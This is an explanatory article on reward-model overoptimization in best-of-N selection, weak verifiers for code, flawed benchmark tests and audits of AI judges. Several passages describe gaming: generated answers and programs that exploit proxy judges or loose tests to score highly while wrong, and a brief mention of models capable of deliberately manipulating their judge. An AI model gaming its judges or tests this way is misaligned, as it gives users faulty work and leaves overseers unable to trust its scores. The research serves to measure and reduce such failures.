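For best-of-N, the average gold score fits the formula

R = d(a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-N depends only on N. The coefficient a is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and b is the rate at which the judge's errors eat into it. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new scores well. That test is better evidence than the original fit, since many two-parameter formulas can fit a single hump after the fact.

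The slope of R is a − 2b·d, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where its value is a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/(2b), the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The table uses invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
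| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

With these coefficients, best-of-16 achieves 90% of the possible gain, and using seven times the best N loses only 5% of it. The gain would not disappear until N reached about 24 million. On a curve like this, choosing a moderate N as a precaution sacrifices little of the gain. Halving b would double the height of the peak and quadruple the KL divergence at which it occurs.

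### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score from the proxy's size.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, while using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data.

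Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how the gain from best-of-N depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. Their gold model, which provides the true score, has 70 billion parameters. The proxies come from a different model family and have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest gold score that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. The peak gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a √(log M) fit explained 99.2% of the variation, while a fit proportional to M explained 57.1%.

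With growth this slow, further gains require far more comparisons. On the fitted curve, repeating the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. A curve in log M, which fits the smallest proxy almost as well, gives 150 million. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data, but collecting either number of comparisons from human labelers would be impractical.

The square root comes from a simple model in which answers have independent, normally distributed true scores with standard deviation σ. Aouad and colleagues prove that no selection method can then gain more than the smaller of σ√(2K) and σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)), where K is the KL divergence and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the comparisons contain too little information to support further selection, and increasing N adds risk without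 benefit.

Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with one of 6 billion. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Because they tested only two sizes, this is weak evidence of a general rule.

The same judge can also guide reinforcement learning, which updates the generator instead of choosing among its answers. The gold score then follows R = d(a − b·log d), which peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, and its gold score peaked at a higher KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing how much different methods have optimized. The two methods look similar when the gold score is plotted against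 the proxy score, though reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold score. Penalizing KL divergence during training had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers thought this might depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues also used the reinforcement learning formula to estimate how much it helps to retrain the judge on fresh labels during optimization. If a and b stay constant and the distances add across rounds, splitting a total distance d into k rounds, each with a new judge, adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. This estimate comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it suggests that an expert iteration loop with a learned judge should update the judge as well as the generator.

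### Why independent noise cannot explain the downturn

If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise were both normally distributed, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score as N grows but would never fall, as the algebra of style selection showed.

Real gold scores are not exactly normal. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions had longer tails on the low side. But the conclusion holds for gold scores of any shape, as long as the noise is independent and the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for normal noise. Under those conditions, a higher proxy score always makes a higher gold score more likely. A downturn therefore requires noise of another shape, such as heavy-tailed noise, or errors that depend on the answer.

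Gao and colleagues think the second explanation is the main one. As N grows, the selected answers become less like those in the proxy's training data, and patterns that held in that data no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were better in every training comparison, the proxy will keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They attribute the coefficient b to failures of this kind, but did not test the explanation separately.

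### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If unfamiliar answers cause the downturn, a penalty on unfamiliarity should reduce it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) builds a selection rule on this idea. The method freezes the reward model and trains a small second network to predict the numbers that the reward model computes for each answer at one of its intermediate layers. The training data are the generator's ordinary answers to a set of questions, so the second network's prediction error is larger for answers unlike these. At selection time, the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward score and returns the candidate with the highest result.

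The true score in these tests was whether the final answer was correct, not a gold model's score. The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and the main judge was a reward model from the OpenAssistant project (OASST). The second network was trained only on questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The other two test sets, MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), were harder. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

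| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward score minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The first row confirms that the rise and fall does not come from using a reward model as the true score. On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall and raised the peak by 3.3 points. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward score and choosing the most familiar answer worked best.

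However, a familiar answer is not necessarily correct. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the format the prompt requested, while the answer the penalty favored on another question was short, correct and properly formatted. Some of the gain may therefore come from rejecting badly formatted answers. The method could also reject a correct solution because it is unusual, which matters more on problems where ordinary attempts fail.

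### Adapting to the spread of scores

Other methods keep the score but favor the highest-scoring answer less strictly. Soft best-of-N picks one of the N candidates at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. In a test by Khalaf and colleagues, the proxy score agreed with the true score except among the top 5% of answers, where the true score fell as the proxy score rose. Well-tuned soft best-of-N achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. InferenceTimePessimism favors high scores less strongly still, because its selection probability grows only linearly with the score.

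Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that the right amount of caution depends on the prompt. If only a few candidates come near the maximum score, a cautious rule will often miss them. If many do, aggressive selection gains little and is more exposed to the judge's errors. They call this second case heavy-tailed, meaning that high scores are common, not that the judge makes extreme errors.

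Their method scales the scores to between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the top ones crowd toward 1. It uses about √N of the top scores and a standard statistic, the Hill estimator, which gives a number κ that is larger when the crowding is greater. It then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ, and picks a candidate at random with a weight of

(1 + (α − 1)·r/λ)^(1/(α − 1))

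where r is the candidate's score and λ controls how strongly the method favors high scores. When α is close to 1, the weight is almost exponential, as in soft best-of-N. When α is 2, it is linear. With λ = 0.1, a candidate scoring 1.0 is about 148 times as likely to win as one scoring 0.5 in the exponential case, 2.9 times at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times at α = 2.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with three generators and four reward models on GSM8K, harder competition mathematics problems, and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, with N up to 1,024. They also ran a simulation in the style of Gao and colleagues, in which a reward model supplied the true score. The true score rose and then fell under ordinary and soft best-of-N, and it leveled off early under InferenceTimePessimism. Best-of-Tails reached a higher true score than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the fall.

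The method has its own settings to tune, and its estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 samples. It also adapts only to the judge's scores, which show how many candidates are rated near the top but not whether those ratings are correct. It would make the same cautious adjustment whether the judge correctly gave high scores to many good answers or overrated many bad ones.

### Choosing N from a limited number of true scores

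A developer can also keep ordinary best-of-N and look for the N that gives the highest expected true score. HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, calculates how the expected true score changes with N, and finds where the change is zero. In the earlier example, where the true score at percentile u is u − 0.5·u^20, this happens at about 7.8, so the best choice is N = 8. In a repeat of the gold-model design, using 44-million-parameter proxies trained on up to 80,000 comparisons, HedgeTune found the peak in true score in the runs where overoptimization appeared.

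HedgeTune needs a true score for every sampled answer. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one per prompt, such as a user's rating of the answer a deployed model gave. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u of the judge's scores by N·u^(N−1), provided no scores tie. At N = 16, an answer at the 95th percentile counts 7.4 times and a median answer almost not at all. The method draws extra, unrated answers to find each rated answer's percentile, then takes a weighted average of the ratings. To reduce noise, it also predicts ratings for the unrated answers and uses the real ratings to correct errors in those predictions.

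The researchers compared two rules for choosing N from the estimates. The first picks the N with the highest estimated accuracy. The second, the "safe" rule, picks the N whose improvement over a single answer has the highest lower confidence bound, and uses N = 1 if no bound is above zero. They tested both rules on GSM8K with three generators and two judges, the OASST model and a newer reward model called Skywork. The table gives the change in accuracy from a single answer, in percentage points.

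| Judge | Generator | Always N = 256 | N with highest estimate | N from safe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| OASST | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| OASST | Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2-2B | +23.7 | +22.9 | +20.6 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | +15.9 | +15.1 | +14.1 |
| Skywork | Qwen3.5-4B | +3.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |

The choice of judge mattered far more than the choice of N. With Llama as the generator, best-of-256 lost half a point with one judge and gained 16 points with the other. For Qwen with the OASST judge, the best N was 1, which means no selection. Picking the N with the highest estimate still lowered accuracy in 73% of repeated trials, while the safe rule lowered it in 14%. The safe rule gains less when the judge is good.

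That 14% is well above the 5% that the theory allows in very large samples. A large N causes difficulty because it puts nearly all the weight on a few top-ranked answers. If no scores tie, n rated answers are worth only about 2n/N equally weighted ones. With 3,973 prompts and N = 256, that is 31, and Schweisthal and colleagues measured about 25. The estimates are therefore least reliable at large N, where overoptimization is also most likely.

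### What a simulated truth leaves out

In the gold-model experiments, the "true" score comes from a reward model that has biases learned from its own training data. The proxy learns from the gold model's labels, so it tends to pick up the same biases, even if the two models come from different families. When selection favors answers that both models score too highly, the gold score rises and the rise is recorded as an improvement.

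This can hide most of the problem. In the second row of the earlier style table, quality has a variance of 0.1 and style a variance of 0.5. If both the proxy and gold models score the sum of the two, best-of-16 raises the gold score by 1.37 points, exactly as much as the proxy score, so the simulation shows no overoptimization at any N. Quality itself rises by only 0.23 points.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the mismatch between labels and what people want. They did not study deliberate manipulation of the judge because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that their formulas might fail for models capable of it. Their riddle gives a small example of a fault in the gold model. At N = 30,000, the selected answer called a pothole "a structural vulnerability" that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher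 than the 0.48 it gave "A sponge".

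## Tests on code and mathematics, where the verifier can be checked

For programs and mathematics problems, researchers can measure how good the selected answers are without treating a second reward model as the truth. They accept candidates with a weak test, then score the accepted ones with a stronger test. For a program, the weak test might be a dozen inputs and the stronger one several hundred. The share of accepted programs that also pass the stronger test is the precision of the weak one. The stronger test can have faults too, but anyone who doubts a verdict can run the program on the disputed input and check the output.

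### How often at least one sample passes

Much of the interest in drawing very large numbers of samples goes back to *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples passes (pass@k averaged over problems). On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one sample each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt.

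Coverage often followed the formula exp(a·k^b), where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% at five samples, close to the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues measured. At 1,000 samples it predicts 65%, only about nine points more than at 250.

If each sample had the same 15.9% chance of solving every problem, ten samples would have solved 82% of them. Coverage grows more slowly because many problems have far lower pass rates. These problems use up most of the extra samples, and nearly all the candidates for them are wrong, so by the precision formula a verifier needs its lowest false positive rate on them.

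Coverage helps little when nothing can pick out the correct sample. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a reward model chose the answer, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

Brown and colleagues measured coverage in mathematics by matching final answers, and checked this method by reading the working in 105 accepted answers to GSM8K problems. The reasoning was sound in 96 and unsound in six. The other three were answers to a problem whose stored answer was wrong. Matching the final answer is therefore a fairly good test of reasoning on such problems. The problem with the wrong stored answer was also the only one for which a larger Llama model never matched the stored answer in 10,000 attempts.

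The tests for code had more serious faults. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had flaky test suites, which can pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. Two of these problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference solutions sorted the items, but some candidates left them unsorted and passed only when the order happened to be right. Such lucky passes become more likely as more samples are drawn. If each wrong program has a 1% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 250 will pass. Removing the flaky problems gave similar coverage, so their effect on these results was small.

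The second faulty set was CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. Brown and colleagues ran the dataset's tests on the solutions it lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, at least one listed solution failed. Some tests accepted only one of several valid outputs, and others used inputs that the problem description rules out.

### The ceiling on resampling

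Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often programs that pass a weak test are wrong. They used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They took the original unit tests as the verifier and judged whether programs were correct with the much larger test suites HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They drew at least 200 samples per HumanEval task from each model, including 1,000 per task from one of the weakest, and 50 per MBPP task.

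They first removed tasks on which the two suites contradicted each other. They also removed 28 MBPP tasks where all programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, regardless of which model wrote them, which suggests a bug in the extended suite. The original tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of the 150 remaining HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 remaining MBPP tasks.

The procedure draws programs until one passes the tests, then returns it. The chance that this program is correct equals the tests' precision on that task, which is the share of passing programs that are correct. This chance is the same whether the program passed on the first draw or the 500th. Even with unlimited draws, accuracy on the benchmark can therefore rise only to the average precision across tasks. If a stronger model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than that, a weaker model using this procedure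 can't match it, however many programs it draws.

A simplified model from the paper, with values based on Llama 3.1 8B, illustrates the size of this ceiling. The generator solves 87% of attempts on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% on the hard tasks that make up the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so 96% of accepted programs are correct on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. A single attempt is right 56% of the time. Unlimited resampling raises this to 72%, so it cannot bring the generator level with a model that scores higher than that on its first attempt.

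In the experiments, many of the weaker models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. The less accurate a model was on single attempts, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong, and the relation was nearly linear. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that happen to fit the tests. Part of the pattern follows from the precision formula alone, because more of a weaker model's programs are wrong. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how often each model's wrong programs pass.

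The models, which included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-3, Code Llama and Cohere's Command family, all date from 2024 or earlier. The argument for a ceiling applies to any generator, but a newer model would have a different ceiling on the same tests. The ceiling also applies only if no check beyond the original tests is used to choose among the passing programs.

### When a wrong answer has a cost

Coverage curves treat a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. In software it is often worse, because a program with a hidden bug can do more harm than a message that no solution was found. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a false positive a negative value. The table applies this scoring to the simplified model above, assuming computation is free.

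| Cost of a false positive | 1 attempt | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.17 | −0.41 |

If a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, the best limit is two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the best limit is one. If it does more than about five times as much, it is better not to use the generator at all.

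This happens because a rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. The chance that a task is hard is 42% before the first attempt, 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. A program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. This is consistent with the argument for the ceiling, because precision on any one task stays the same, but the tasks that still need a third attempt are mostly hard.

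The measured curves had the same shape. Stroebl and colleagues shuffled the 200 HumanEval samples for each task 1,000 times and averaged the reward at each limit on attempts. With a cost of 4, the best limit was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. The rate of false positives rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, so at low costs those families had much higher best limits. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. A best limit below ten attempts is therefore common in these experiments but not a general rule, and it depends on a cost that each user has to estimate.

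### What the false positives look like

Stroebl and colleagues read ten false positives chosen at random. One program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, converted every number to an integer and passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another failed on an empty input, and a third used a loop so slow that it timed out on larger inputs. Some verdicts are disputable because the task descriptions often don't define what should happen with unusual inputs. For example, programs for one HumanEval task failed the extended tests because they raised an error when given an empty list, instead of returning an empty list as the tests required.

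False positives were also less readable. In a separate experiment, the prompts asked for a particular naming style, a maximum line length or comments in the code. Programs that passed only the original tests followed these instructions less often than programs that passed both suites, for every model and on all four measures. The original tests do not check style, so a user who relies on them gets less readable code as well as bugs. The comparison doesn't establish that poor style causes errors, because a hard task could make a model worse at both style and correctness.

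### Finding inputs that separate the candidates

A developer can raise the ceiling by improving the test. New tests are hard to write when nobody knows the correct outputs, but a developer can compare candidate programs with each other. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a language model to look at two candidates, run them, and search for a valid input on which they disagree. All the candidates then run on the inputs it finds. For each input, each candidate in the largest group with identical outputs gets one vote, and the candidate with the most votes is selected.

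The generators were Qwen3 models, newer than any in the HumanEval experiments. The table shows results for the larger one, which has 235 billion parameters. Each cell gives the percentage of selected programs that passed the benchmark's tests, first with 8 candidates per problem and then with 64.

| Selection by | USACO | OJBench | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 75.4, 75.4 | 37.1, 37.1 | 39.7, 39.7 |
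| Reward model | 75.8, 73.6 | 37.6, 34.9 | 39.7, 34.4 |
| Votes on randomly generated inputs | 81.8, 82.2 | 43.8, 44.2 | 46.7, 45.4 |
| Votes on inputs from the trained model | 83.0, 84.1 | 45.9, 48.6 | 49.9, 50.9 |

With 64 candidates, the reward model did worse than a random choice on all three benchmarks. The gold-model experiments showed the same kind of decline, but here the true score comes from running programs. Voting on the trained model's inputs gave the best results and improved with more candidates, though it selects a wrong answer when most of the candidates share the same mistake.

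The search also exposed errors in the benchmarks. In one problem, the goal is to find the highest total score from repeatedly removing two neighboring numbers from a list, where each removal scores the difference between them. Two programs had passed every benchmark test, but on the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, one returned 159, the correct maximum, and the other returned 167, which no sequence of allowed removals can reach. The wrong program did not apply part of the rule about neighbors. Ma and colleagues conclude that benchmark suites are imperfect verifiers, so the percentages in the table are probably somewhat too high.

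### Tests that are too loose and tests that are too strict

Training sets for coding agents contain larger tasks like those in SWE-bench. Each has an issue (the description of the bug), a reference fix written by a person, and the tests that the person submitted with it. The standard check is that the tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference fix. This shows that the tests can distinguish one correct fix from no fix, but not that they reject a wrong fix.

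In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong fixes that pass the tests. They started with 21,099 tasks from three public datasets, and 17,861 passed the standard check. A language model with access to the reference fix, the tests and a command line then judged whether each task's tests were adequate by writing alternative fixes and running the real scoring program on them. On 5,351 of the validated tasks (30.0%), a plausible but wrong fix written from the issue alone received full marks.

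That 30.0% is a share of tasks, so it doesn't directly measure how often an ordinary generator would write such a fix, which could be rare on many of them. But even a rare fix has many chances to appear in a large batch of samples. Running the tests settled whether a fix passed, but a language model judged whether it was wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues strengthened the tests for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks so that they still accepted the reference fix, and training against stronger tests gave better results on separate problems.

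Other tests reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a benchmark of 500 problems that software engineers had already screened for faulty tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that were not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not include.

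In one case, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails before any test runs.

Stroebl and colleagues consider wrongly rejected programs less of a problem than wrongly accepted ones, because the developer can draw more samples. That holds if the test rejects correct programs at random. But a test that requires a name the task doesn't state selects programs in which the model guessed or remembered that name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them required an unstated parameter, and the model's reasoning included the possibility that the parameter had been added in a later version of the software. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Passing such tasks partly measures what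 the model saw in training.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where one would expect overly strict tests to be concentrated. These 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark, which helps explain why assessments of the whole set differ. The research group Epoch AI describes the error rate as "relatively low" in its analysis of the benchmark, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page has the label "Flawed".

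OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken too. The faults counted included tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, and human engineers did so in 9.4%. Both figures are far below the 30.0% in *Arctic-SWE*, but the two studies used different tasks and methods. The OpenAI reviewers examined only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged and recorded one main fault for each, whereas *Arctic-SWE* had a model try to beat the tests on every task.

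### Patches that maintainers would not merge

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into its code, apply a broader standard than any test suite. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, compared the two. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

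People's judgments vary, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR used that figure as the baseline, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests.

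Some of the rejected patches were false positives in the strict sense, because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests' precision therefore depends on whether "good" means a working fix or a patch that a project would accept. The reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

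The models had only one attempt at each patch, which made the test harder than ordinary work, where a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR does not interpret the result as a limit on what the models can do, and suspects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and the study covered only three projects. The single attempt is still the relevant case for selection, because a pipeline that keeps whatever passes the tests keeps the patch without revision.

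### Proof checkers

A proof checker is the limiting case of a stronger test. If it accepts no invalid proofs, precision is 100% however rarely the generator succeeds, so the ceiling disappears and more samples can only help. The remaining limit is whether the generator ever produces a valid proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), an essay on the future of formal verification, calls writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because the checker is a small, verified program and an invalid proof has almost no chance of getting through.

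The length of the proof then hardly matters. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof that the company's model Claude wrote in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reviewers took months to verify the original 129-page proof from 1995. A reader who trusts the checker has to confirm only that the Lean proof's final statement, and the definitions it uses, express the theorem. That is a short task, because the theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

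Statements about software are harder to get right. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list and asks for a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement and has a very short proof, which the checker would be right to accept. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A generator that draws many samples is likely to find the empty-list program early, so a gap in the statement has the same effect as a missing test case.

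Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points, which are small programs that feed varied inputs to a library to try to make it crash. Each proof establishes only that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on the inputs the proof specifies, all under 64 megabytes.

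Testing could never cover that range, since the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. But the proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and only to the parts of each library that the entry points reach. They also don't show that the output is correct, since an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy the same no-crash property.

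## Audits of AI judges that choose among answers

Most requests to a language model come with no test suite or formal statement to prove, so developers often use a second language model as the judge. Researchers audit such a judge by letting it choose or accept candidates whose quality they can measure in another way, then checking how good the selected ones are.

### Ranking the answers to one prompt

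A common way to check a judge is to correlate its scores with reference scores over a large pool of answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested whether this correlation shows how well a judge picks the best answer to a single prompt. It used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate answers to each. Two candidates came from Llama-3.3-70B under the same instructions, one from that model under different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each candidate from 0 to 100 without seeing the others.

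Across all the answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Landesberg then subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, which leaves only the differences between candidates for the same prompt. The correlation between these differences, called the within-prompt correlation, was 0.27.

The overall correlation is higher because prompts differ more than candidates do. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation combines agreement about prompts with agreement about candidates:

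r = √(0.74 · 0.81) · r_between + √(0.26 · 0.19) · r_within

The second term is only 0.06, so 0.41 of the 0.47 reflects agreement about which prompts got good answers. That agreement doesn't help best-of-N, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

To measure what the judge's choices were worth, Landesberg used recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best candidate − quality of a random pick)

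Each quality is an average over prompts, but the formula also works for a single prompt. In an example from the paper, four candidates have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.7425, so the possible gain is 0.1575. A judge that gives all four the same score picks at random, so its recovery is 0%. A judge that ties the first two at the top averages 0.80, for a recovery of 37%. A judge that puts the second candidate first has a recovery of −27%, which is worse than picking at random.

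GPT-5's recovery on the benchmark was 21.0%. It picked the best candidate for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

Theory predicts a figure close to this. If quality and score are normal within each prompt, with correlation ρ, the winner's expected quality is ρ·m_N above average and the best candidate's is m_N above average, so the judge recovers a fraction ρ of the possible gain for any N. In the earlier style table, the judge facing nearly equal candidates had a ρ of 0.41, which is why it achieved about two fifths of the possible gain. For GPT-5 the formula gives 27%, and Landesberg attributes the remaining shortfall to ties and departures from the normal model.

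GPT-5, the judge, used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs from the same prompt. On 99% of prompts, at least two candidates tied for the top score, so the final choice among them was random. The judge therefore contributed almost entirely by excluding weaker candidates.

A finer scale would probably not solve this. In Landesberg's simulation of a judge with a fixed amount of error, rounding scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The larger problem seems to be that GPT-5 gives similar answers the same round number. Averaging five scores per candidate reduced ties at the top from 99% of prompts to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4% on a subset of 500 prompts. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores cannot help either, because it leaves the winner and the ties unchanged.

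The reference scores are also uncertain. They came with the data from an earlier evaluation pipeline, and Landesberg used them without rebuilding them from human votes, so errors in them may explain some of the missing recovery. But recovery was also low, at 30%, on 512 mathematics problems with an objective reference, where each problem had 32 candidates marked right or wrong. The within-prompt correlation there was 0.30.

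Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

A recovery of 21% is not typical of all AI judges. The overall correlation ranks these five judges correctly, so it can be useful for comparing judges on one set of candidates, but it is unreliable across different sets. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful fifth candidate to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the four ordinary candidates apart.

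The test closest to ordinary best-of-N drew all four candidates from one generator. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. With 24 prompts, the test was too small to estimate recovery reliably.

### Comparing answers in pairs

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to pick the better one when it compares them directly. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. Ties fell from 59.8% of pairs under separate scoring to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Among the pairs that separate scoring had tied but the reference ranked differently, GPT-5 nearly always chose one answer, and 78.5% of those choices were right. The judge could therefore provide much of the information best-of-N needed that was missing from its separate scores.

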